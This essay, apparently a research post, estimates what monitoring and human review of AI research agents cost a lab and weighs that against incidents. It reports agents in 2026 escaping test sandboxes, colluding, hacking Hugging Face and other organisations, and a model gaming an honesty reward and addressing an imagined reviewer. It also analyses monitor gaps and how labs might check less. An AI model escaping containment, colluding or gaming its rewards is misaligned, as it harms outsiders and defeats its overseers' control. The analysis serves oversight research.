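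The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, but it can be estimated from how companies divide their spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that a company minimising its costs spends on each input until an extra dollar would bring the same benefit whichever input it went to. Each input's share of the budget then equals its exponent, or elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If computing accounts for nearly all the rest, its exponent is about two thirds, and diverting 6% of it slows research by about 4%.

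That inference relies on the labs having judged the value of chips and researchers correctly. It also uses a cost share from before agents did much of the work. Agents add a lot of research labour, and how this affects the value of chips depends on whether labour can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labs substitute between researchers and computing power. The result depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the labs bought far more computing power per employee. If experiment size is ignored, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and anything above 1 counts as easy substitution. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large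 as the latest model, then each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers as models grew, and labs kept paying for experiments anyway. The estimate is then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Suppose the exponent starts at two thirds and agents then multiply a lab's effective research labour by ten, with the same chips.

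| Can labour replace experiments? | Exponent on computing power afterwards | Speed lost by diverting 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity of 2.58) | 0.33 | 2% |
| Not at all (elasticity of zero) | 1 | 6% |

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and could not tell which version was right. They also assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The disagreement matters less here than for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because the loss stays between 2% and 6% either way.

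The share of chips that monitors use is more likely to change the result. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI did not give the share itself. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, the share used by monitors that need a fifth as much computing as the agents would have risen from 0.02% to 2%. If agents came to use half of all research computing, the monitors would use 10%, and with an exponent of two thirds the lab would lose about 7% of its speed.

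### If research is waiting for experiments anyway

Human checks may slow research much less than the formula suggests if experiments, rather than people or agents, limit its pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, new algorithms come from experiments, and the number of researchers is not a variable. They adopted the assumption partly because it was plausible and partly because it kept the model simple.

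Suppose a lab's chips can run ten experiments a day while its agents propose 100. People need to approve only the ten that will run, and they can read tomorrow's plans while today's experiments run. If they can approve 12 a day, review doesn't reduce the number of experiments. If they can approve only eight, the lab loses a fifth of its experiments.

A project's finishing date depends on its longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Planners of large projects have used this idea, called critical-path scheduling, since 1959. A review can run alongside that chain without delaying the project, unless the next experiment depends on the review's outcome.

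Whether human review or automated monitoring slows research more depends on whether the lab is short of people or chips. When chips are the bottleneck, human review can add almost no delay, but every chip used for monitoring is unavailable for research. When the lab has spare chips but too few people, human review slows research much more than monitoring does. A lab could avoid a lot of delay by finding out which resource is scarce before it chooses its checks.

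A shortage of chips would also limit how fast research could go without checks, and so how much speed there is to lose. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models what happens if the supply of AI researchers becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed. With one common setting, software progress never exceeds six times its present speed. Economists' estimates of how badly a shortage of one input holds back another put the maximum anywhere from two to 100 times the present speed. Adding five days of checks per 100 days gives these results, even if none of the checking can be done while waiting for experiments.

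| Maximum speed-up that chips allow | Speed-up with five days of checks | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 6 | 4.6 | 23% |
| 100 | 17 | 83% |

People who doubt that AI research will accelerate much should therefore expect human checks to slow it fairly little, while people who expect explosive acceleration should expect the checks to slow it a great deal, provided the lab keeps doing them in the same way.

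### A lab with only one week

The best-known argument that faster researchers would greatly speed up AI research, even with the same chips, is a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. The post, by Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the work, describes three imaginary companies.

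| | Time to work in | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody better than today's median researcher |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As at a frontier lab |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All as good as the best |

Greenblatt compares three hypothetical companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp's staff have a year to think of experiments, write the code and learn from the results, while SlowCorp's have only a week. He guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. If losing that much time and talent would slow progress so much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp, which represents a lab with fully automated research, to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

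One objection is that losing researchers may hurt a lab more than gaining them helps, because labs may have settled on a sensible balance between chips and researchers. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat but gains little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt replies that today's balance is unlikely to be special, since machine learning has thrived while its computing power has grown by a factor of more than ten million since 2012. To allow for researchers getting in each other's way, he also gives AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff, whereas SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff. But both the tenth and the 20 are guesses, and nobody has tested them by running a lab for a week.

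Whatever the right number is, the thought experiment shows why waiting for people would hurt such a lab. AutomatedCorp's researchers work at 50 times human speed, so one that waits eight hours for an approval with nothing else to do loses 400 hours of work, or ten human working weeks. A lab that made every important step wait for a person would lose most of the time its researchers' speed saves. If the speed-up is 20, Greenblatt's best guess, the formula's five days of checks per 100 would halve it to ten.

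### Can more agents make up for the delay?

A lab could try to make up the lost time by running more agents at once, but *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why this has limits. A second factory doubles output, but a second research team adds nothing if it only makes the same discovery as the first. More researchers help only as long as the lab can divide the problem among them, keep them from repeating one another's work and combine what they find.

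Some steps have to happen in sequence. The calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. Trammell, of the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can find the next.

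Greenblatt's allowance for crowding gives a rough idea of how many extra agents a lab would need. He says it is equivalent to progress growing with the number of researchers to the power 0.7 as a company goes from 800 to 4,000 staff, and to the power 0.3 as it goes from 4,000 to 200,000. The table generously assumes that the extra agents' work needs no extra checking.

| Speed to win back | Agents needed at a power of 0.7 | Agents needed at a power of 0.3 |
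|---|---|---|
| 21% loss | 1.4 times as many | 2.2 times as many |
| 72% loss | 6 times as many | 66 times as many |

Extra agents could plausibly make up for a modest delay but not a large one, particularly since each would need chips and a monitor.

Trammell thinks automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records instantly. But copies of one model tend to approach problems in similar ways, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says there has been little research on how many agents can usefully work together, and proposes giving increasingly large groups a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The same experiment could measure how much checks slow research if half the groups had to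 wait for human approval.

### Checks and the feedback loop

Human checks also reduce what a lab gains from each new model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if a model scoring one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, made AI research at least 15% more productive. In September 2026 they estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point and thought it was rising. That estimate was based on engineers' reports, which probably overstated the gain.

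A better model shortens the agents' work but not the five days of human checking. To become 15% more productive, the lab in the first example would need a new model that makes the unchecked part of its research about 20% more productive. The lab in the second example would need one that makes that part about 85% more productive. A lab that kept its human checks at a fixed length could therefore stay below the threshold with models that would otherwise put it above. This would be a drawback for a lab trying to win a race and a benefit for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down.

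The threshold is very uncertain because it depends on estimates of algorithmic progress from 2024 and on an index that covers only part of what makes a model useful for research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a similar loop, and its results depend mainly on three numbers, one of which is the initial speed-up from automation. Time-consuming checks would lower that initial speed-up.

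### The oversight gap

A lab can avoid all of this delay by checking less. To show when this is happening, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a lab's research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing what agents produce. A lab may have the staff and tools for this and still have a large gap, because it decides that using them would take too much time or money.

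Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records, which makes them easier to check than people, and they free researchers to do the checking. More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes. But automation lengthens review queues and can erode reviewers' skills. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, because one more approved training run could produce a larger jump in ability than it does today.

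EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has modelled how the AI work that goes into building new models divides between work that makes them easier to oversee and work that makes them harder to oversee. Under the model's central assumptions, work that makes oversight harder settles at about 25% of the total, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Detecting and fixing misbehaviour would have to be three to six times as effective as the model assumes to bring that share just under 10%. If a lab could achieve this only by having people check for three to six times as long, the speed-up of 4.2 in the first example would fall to between 2.9 and 2. The model probably overstates the problem for present agents because it assumes that all misbehaviour passes itself on to later models, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true today.

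In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Several would help to estimate what checks cost and what a lab gets in return.

| Metric | What the lab would record | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing agents' output | Staff time that checks use |
| Distribution of computing power | Computing used by each research activity | The monitors' share, if the lab counts it separately |
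| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take with and without approval | How often agents have to wait |
| Oversight retrospectives | Faults in agents' work, how much review it had and when someone found them | What each level of review catches |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often checks catch an agent told to sabotage research | How well the checks work against a hostile agent |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by agents to undermine research | How much checking the lab needs |

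Chan and colleagues think companies could most easily start with the permission lists, software that tracks how researchers use their time, and surveys about AI's part in major decisions. Retrospectives would take the most work, because the lab would have to label which parts of each product an agent had made and agree on what counts as a fault. Agreeing on faults is hard for a research conclusion that may not look wrong until a year later.

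Even with all 14, a lab would not know how much its checks slow its research, because hours spent on review don't measure delay. A reviewer might spend ten minutes on a change that had waited two days, or a whole day on one that held nobody up. To estimate *h*, the lab would also have to record when work was waiting for a check and whether other work could have gone ahead.

### No lab has published the number

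As of early December 2026, no lab has published a measurement of how much checks slow its research, though some have published related figures. Bodkin and colleagues list what the two most open companies have released. Anthropic has given figures for its staff's productivity, AI's role in development, its ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do, and the resources they use. OpenAI has published similar figures, along with the pace of its experiments and how often people have to step in. Neither company has said how much faster it would go without its checks, or at what level of any of these metrics it would limit automation.

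Part of the reason may be that the slowdown is hard to measure. METR (2026) notes that running an experiment to accurately estimate how much AI speeds up researchers is very difficult. Checks change that speedup by a smaller amount, which would be even harder to detect. Comparing teams with and without checks would also mean leaving some teams unchecked, although a lab could limit the trial to low-risk work.

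Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method for a related question: labs could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A lab could also ask how much more progress they would make if approvals came instantly. The answers would be rough, since people have misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work, but they would show whether managers think the loss is nearer 2% or 20%.

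## What does it cost a lab not to check?

If monitoring slows a lab's research by 3%, the lab loses about 11 days of progress a year. In 2026, OpenAI paused much of its most advanced training twice, for a total of 25 days, each time after its agents escaped from a test environment. The first time, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. The second time, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but OpenAI still had to pause.

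### The evaluations that no monitor read

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant most of the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The agents reached the internet anyway. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, largely to find answers to the test. In an outside investigation, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and 700 of them joined the attack.

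OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's existing monitors covered many frontier training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran that reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

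The agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they made the connection the next day. OpenAI has since calculated that the monitoring system it had in late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, at least nine days earlier than the 19 July alert.

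That estimate may be somewhat optimistic. For its review of old records, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the system in the calculation was tuned the same way, it could do worse on an incident that nobody has studied yet.

Staff would also have had to act on the page, and earlier warnings had not led them to end the evaluations. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They repaired the damaged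 system, and the evaluations resumed.

Part of the problem was probably the amount of data. OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and they produced data faster than employees could keep up with, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. A monitor that picks out the worst cases would help, but not if the person on call looked at the worst case and judged it harmless.

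Checking beforehand that each task could be solved might also have made the incident less likely. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that could not solve a task kept trying, and some tried increasingly risky things. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable before they start. This takes much less work than monitoring, because a lab has to check each task only once, whereas a monitor has to read every attempt. However, a lab may want some tasks that nobody has solved, to see how far a new model can get.

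### Twenty-five days, and one longer wait

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI did not tell Reuters when the pause began, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the start to late July.

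| Work that stopped | When it resumed | Length of the stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | One workload at a time, with some still waiting in late August | Varied |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | August | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August | Up to 39 days |
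| Some smaller experimental training runs | After 1 September | Not disclosed |
| Second pause: training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | 1 October | 11 days |

The 39 days begin on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and end on the restart date given in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The actual delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI has not said when the run would otherwise have started or continued.

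A day of paused training sets the whole lab back by less than a day. Fortune reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during OpenAI's pause. If the paused work accounted for half of the lab's progress, two weeks without it would set the lab back seven days. Some of the staff who moved to security and alignment during the pause also did work that OpenAI would have needed eventually.

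Not all of the August delay came from the attack. Astra was not involved in the attack, but its possible critical cyberattack capabilities were another reason to stop, because OpenAI's safety policy committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. The company told reporters that the new measures were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, though the attack had made them more urgent. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but nobody outside the company can say how many of those days it would have lost without the attack.

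The known dollar cost is small by comparison. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*, so the computing cost equaled roughly one to three hours of revenue. The estimate leaves out staff time, idle chips and late products. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total.

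The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent working on an information-search task reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. This time a monitor was running, and it raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that model's training and planned a new run.

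OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. This pause was shorter than the first but stopped more kinds of work, because staff also lost access to the most capable models. The more a lab automates its research, the more such a pause delays it. If AI doubles a lab's speed, losing all of its agents for 11 days sets the lab back five and a half days, even if no training run stops. Researchers could reduce the delay by going back to older models.

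### Anthropic's three days and 150 engineers

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days after that article, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It had also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of those models and, briefly, its internal ones.

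Those pauses followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. In the three that Anthropic reported on 30 July, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment, so the models did not need to break out. Anthropic had been relying on that one setting and had no real-time monitor. A monitor could have stopped the models once they went online, and checking the settings before the evaluation would have prevented the problem with almost no effort.

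In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview training, which shows how much a lab can save by noticing a problem early. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and had learned to add excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic also changed the environments that had taught it these habits.

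A rollback discards roughly the training done between the start of a fault and its discovery. If a lab checked for faults every 30 days, and faults were equally likely to start on any day, it would have to discard 15 days of training on average. If it checked every three days, it would discard a day and a half. These averages assume that the first check after a fault starts will find it, which is optimistic for a fault as subtle as excessive disclaimers.

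Anthropic's largest disclosed reassignment of staff began in April, before any of the July incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

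If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on this, they put in about 29 years of work. At an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year, that would cost $14 million, close to the top estimate for the computing in OpenAI's investigation. Not all of this cost was due to missing monitors, because Anthropic was catching up with the growth in its own use of agents and would have had to tighten access to its systems in any case. Even with this much work, the engineers overlooked evaluations, where the summer's incidents happened.

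### When would monitoring pay for itself?

Suppose a lab thinks only about its own research speed. Let *p* be the expected number of serious incidents a year without monitoring, *D* the days of progress that each one costs, and *s* the share of those days that monitoring would save. A monitoring system that slows research by 3% pays for itself if

*p* × *s* × *D* > 11

When incidents are rare, *p* is the probability of one in a given year. The table shows how many lost days an incident would have to cause for the lab to break even.

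| Incidents expected per year | Monitoring saves 25% of the delay | Monitoring saves 50% | Monitoring saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 438 days | 219 days | 122 days |
| 0.25 | 175 days | 88 days | 49 days |
| 0.5 | 88 days | 44 days | 24 days |
| 1 | 44 days | 22 days | 12 days |
| 2 | 22 days | 11 days | 6 days |

If an incident delays research by two weeks, monitoring is worthwhile only when incidents are frequent and monitors prevent most of the delay. With one incident a year, monitoring would be worthwhile if it prevented 90% of the delay, but not if it prevented 50%. If an incident delays research by 39 days, a lab that expects one every two years breaks even when monitoring prevents a little over half of the delay. A lab that expects one every ten years would not break even in either case, even if monitoring prevented all of the delay.

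OpenAI's two pauses give a rough idea of how much delay monitoring can prevent. In September, a monitor caught the agent quickly, and the company still lost 11 days. In July, no monitor caught the agents in time, and OpenAI lost 14 days of reinforcement learning and up to 39 days on its largest run. If early detection had limited the July delay to 11 days too, it would have saved 3 to 28 days, or 21% to 72% of the delay.

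If checks saved three days per incident, a lab would need nearly four incidents a year to justify the 3% slowdown. If they saved 28 days, one incident every two and a half years would be enough. Those frequencies assume that each pause stops all of the lab's progress. If a pause stops only half, incidents would have to be twice as frequent to justify the slowdown.

This comparison is crude. The two incidents were very different, some of the 39 days were due to Astra's capabilities, and OpenAI may have made more repairs in September because its first set had proved inadequate. Still, the September pause makes it hard to believe that monitoring would have prevented 90% of July's delay.

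### The repairs that remain

Much of the work during the first pause went into containment. OpenAI moved risky workloads into stronger sandboxes, cut more of them off from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access. An earlier alarm would have limited the attack, but OpenAI would still have had to fix the weaknesses.

The September pause went the same way. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, before restarting, the lab had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI found no easy way for agents to do this while evading its monitors, which suggests that the monitors would have detected many of these escapes. But a lab that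 knows its agents can escape will probably want to fix these weaknesses before it continues, regardless of what its monitors can detect.

Monitoring can even cause a pause in training. Without the alert on 20 September, OpenAI might have kept training for weeks before anyone noticed the agent's queries to the chatbot. It would have lost fewer days that month, but the same weakness could later have led to another attack like the one in July.

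The 11 days also exclude time lost to false alarms. The training run in the earlier example, which stops for six hours a week because staff fail to clear an alarm in time, would lose another 13 days a year. If this happened across a lab, monitoring would take up more than twice as much time as the break-even calculation assumes.

### The part that was missing was small

The 3% figure comes from a lab that monitors 30% of its computing power. OpenAI's monitoring gap in July was probably much smaller, since it already monitored many of its training runs and most of its coding agents. It needed to decide whether to extend monitoring to evaluations.

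Suppose evaluations of this kind use 1% of a lab's computing power. At OpenAI's average overhead of 20%, monitoring them would take 0.2% of the total. If research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, this would slow the lab's research by 0.1%, or about nine hours a year. If an incident would cause a 14-day pause and monitoring would cut that in half, monitoring would save more time than it takes as long as the chance of an incident is above 5% a year.

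Cybersecurity evaluations may need far more monitoring than average. If the monitors used as much computing power as the agents, the lab would lose a little under two days a year, and it would break even if the risk were 26%. By July, OpenAI had good reason to think the risk was higher, since staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission.

The case for checking the riskiest work is therefore much stronger than the case for checking everything, even for a lab that cares only about speed. But the argument has a limit, because a lab has to know in advance which work is riskiest. OpenAI and Anthropic had both put most of their monitoring effort into some kinds of activity, and both had to extend it after their agents got into trouble in others.

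### Harm that the lab does not pay for

The calculations so far leave out what the agents did to anyone outside the lab. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Hugging Face has not said how much it spent in total on its response. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That is between seven and 25 times the computing cost experts estimated for OpenAI's investigation, though the request is not a measure of the damage.

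The attack was one of many incidents. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Kahn reports that some incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. An agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. Each organisation OpenAI notified may have had to pay for its own investigation of what an agent had done.

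Monitoring probably protects outsiders better than it protects the lab's schedule. In September the alarm came early and the disclosed escape went no further than a public chatbot, but the lab still lost 11 days. A monitoring system that prevents only half of the lab's delay might therefore prevent most of the harm to outsiders.

That difference can change the decision. Suppose a day of research progress is worth $20 million to a lab, so a 3% slowdown costs it $220 million a year. Suppose also that without monitoring, the lab has a 50% chance each year of an incident that delays its research by 14 days, at a cost of $280 million. Monitoring would halve that delay.

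| | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring to the lab | $220 million |
| Expected delay that the lab avoids | $70 million |
| Net cost to the lab | $150 million |

On these invented numbers, the lab would choose not to monitor. If monitoring also prevented 90% of the harm to outsiders, it would be worthwhile for the lab and outsiders together once an incident did more than about $333 million of damage to outsiders. Monitoring would still leave the lab $150 million worse off, unless the lab had to pay for some of that damage.

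The lab may have to pay some of outsiders' losses. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, other states have asked it to preserve documents, and the Senate has opened an investigation. A lab that expected to pay outsiders' losses in full would have to add them to *D*, at one day for every $20 million in this example. An incident that did $333 million of damage would then count as about 31 lost days rather than 14.

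## Will a lab with close rivals accept the slowdown?

A lab three months ahead of its nearest rival could pay for monitoring for years before the rival caught up, but it could afford heavy human checking for only a few months. Take the worst case for the leader, in which the rival pays for no checks and moves at the speed the leader used to. If checks slow the leader by a fraction *d*, the leader makes 1 − *d* months of progress each month while the rival makes one. The gap shrinks by *d* months every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts

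*L*/*d* months.

The slowdowns in the table come from earlier examples. Monitors that take 6% of a lab's chips cause a 3% slowdown. Five days of human checks per 100 days of work cause a slowdown of 21%, then 50%, then 72% as agents speed up the rest of the work.

| Slowdown from checks | How long a three-month lead lasts | Leader's position after a year, steady progress | Leader's position after a year, compounding progress |
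|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 months | 2.6 months ahead | 10 months ahead |
| 21% | 14 months | 0.5 months ahead | 0.8 months ahead |
| 50% | 6 months | 3 months behind | 8 months behind |
| 72% | 4 months | 6 months behind | 13 months behind |

The positions are in months of progress at today's speed. The last column assumes that a lab's speed doubles with every 12 months of progress measured this way. This assumption hardly changes when the rival catches up. At a 21% slowdown, it takes 13 months instead of 14. But compounding helps the leader if the slowdown is small and hurts it if the slowdown is large. A leader that loses 3% of its speed pulls further ahead because it reaches each faster stage first, while one that loses half its speed ends the year eight months behind instead of three.

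Human checks slow a lab more as agents improve, so a lab could move from the second row to the fourth without adding any checks. But most rivals also run some checks, and the leader's lead shrinks only by the difference between the two slowdowns. If the rival's checks slow it by 15%, a leader slowed by 21% takes 50 months to lose a three-month lead.

### A race in which caution can lose the prize

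*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competing teams choose their level of safety when each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

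When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, and its project would then succeed with about that probability. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the outcome is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. The runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

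*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is large enough. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader still wins, but because of the runner-up it takes only a fifth of full precautions and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a case where capabilities range from 0 to 2, so dropping all precautions is worth half that range.

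| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk here rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other's progress. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows how much safety it has to cut to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. This partly supports Anthropic's reluctance to publish the details of its own acceleration, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements.

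The model leaves out a lot that matters to labs today. In the model, there is one prize, only the winner can cause a disaster, and nothing goes wrong before the race ends. Every precaution also slows a team at the same rate. In practice, monitoring slows research only a little and human approval may slow it a lot, so a lab under pressure can drop the checks that slow it most and keep the others.

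### When would safety cost the most?

The extra investment a technology needs to stay safe is sometimes called a "safety tax". According to one argument, AI's safety tax will be highest at intermediate levels of capability, when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman.

AI systems about as capable as people would find it hard to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a leading AI lab of their own, and a lab that looked for a hostile system among its agents would have a good chance of finding it. Very advanced systems could do far more damage, but by then researchers, helped by AI, may have learned to build minds that are safe by design and need little supervision. Systems between these two levels would be dangerous, and the methods for making them safe would still be immature.

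Automation could make this middle period worse. Labs can measure gains in capability more easily than gains in safety, so agents may take over capabilities research first. Safety teams would then have more new capabilities to deal with each month, without a matching increase in safety work. If agents were better at safety research than at capabilities research, the tax would fall instead.

The argument is speculative, especially the claim that safety slows a lab very little at the highest levels. A new way of building AI could make the old methods obsolete. But if the argument is roughly right, a lab should save its lead for the middle period. A lab with a three-month lead that loses 3% of its speed for two years still has 2.3 months left, enough to absorb a 72% slowdown for about three months. If it loses 10% instead, it can sustain the same slowdown for only 25 days.

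### Why a selfish lab would still check

A lab that cares only about winning still has reasons to check its agents. Incidents also cause delays, as OpenAI's 25 days of pauses showed. Joshua Saxe, quoted by thezvi, described the first pause as the company acting in its own interest, since nobody wants to train models that break out of their containers, work together against their users and create legal liability.

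thezvi partly agrees, but adds that OpenAI had for a long time taken less care than its own interest required. Self-interest made the company act after the attack on Hugging Face, when it could have acted on the warning signs in May. In the race model, a team always knows how much risk it is taking. A real lab can underestimate the risk until something goes wrong, and its rivals may be making the same mistake.

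Making agents more reliable can also speed up research, at least when the faults being fixed are ones that users notice. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. An agent that stays within its instructions saves some of the time people spend intervening.

A pause is also easier to accept if researchers can keep working during it. Fortune reports that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, even though its largest planned training run was on hold. But more experiments don't necessarily mean more progress, and researchers may have been running smaller ones while they waited.

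Labs also compete for staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. If he is right, the company would have lost some speed even without the pause.

These reasons are strongest for frequent, visible failures and much weaker for a rare catastrophe, or for an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. They also give a lab little incentive to prevent harm to outsiders. A lab acting out of self-interest could therefore run many checks but neglect the ones that address these risks.

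### What OpenAI gave up

Pausing workloads and spending on monitors were sacrifices for OpenAI, which has close rivals. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said workloads would stay paused until they met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring.

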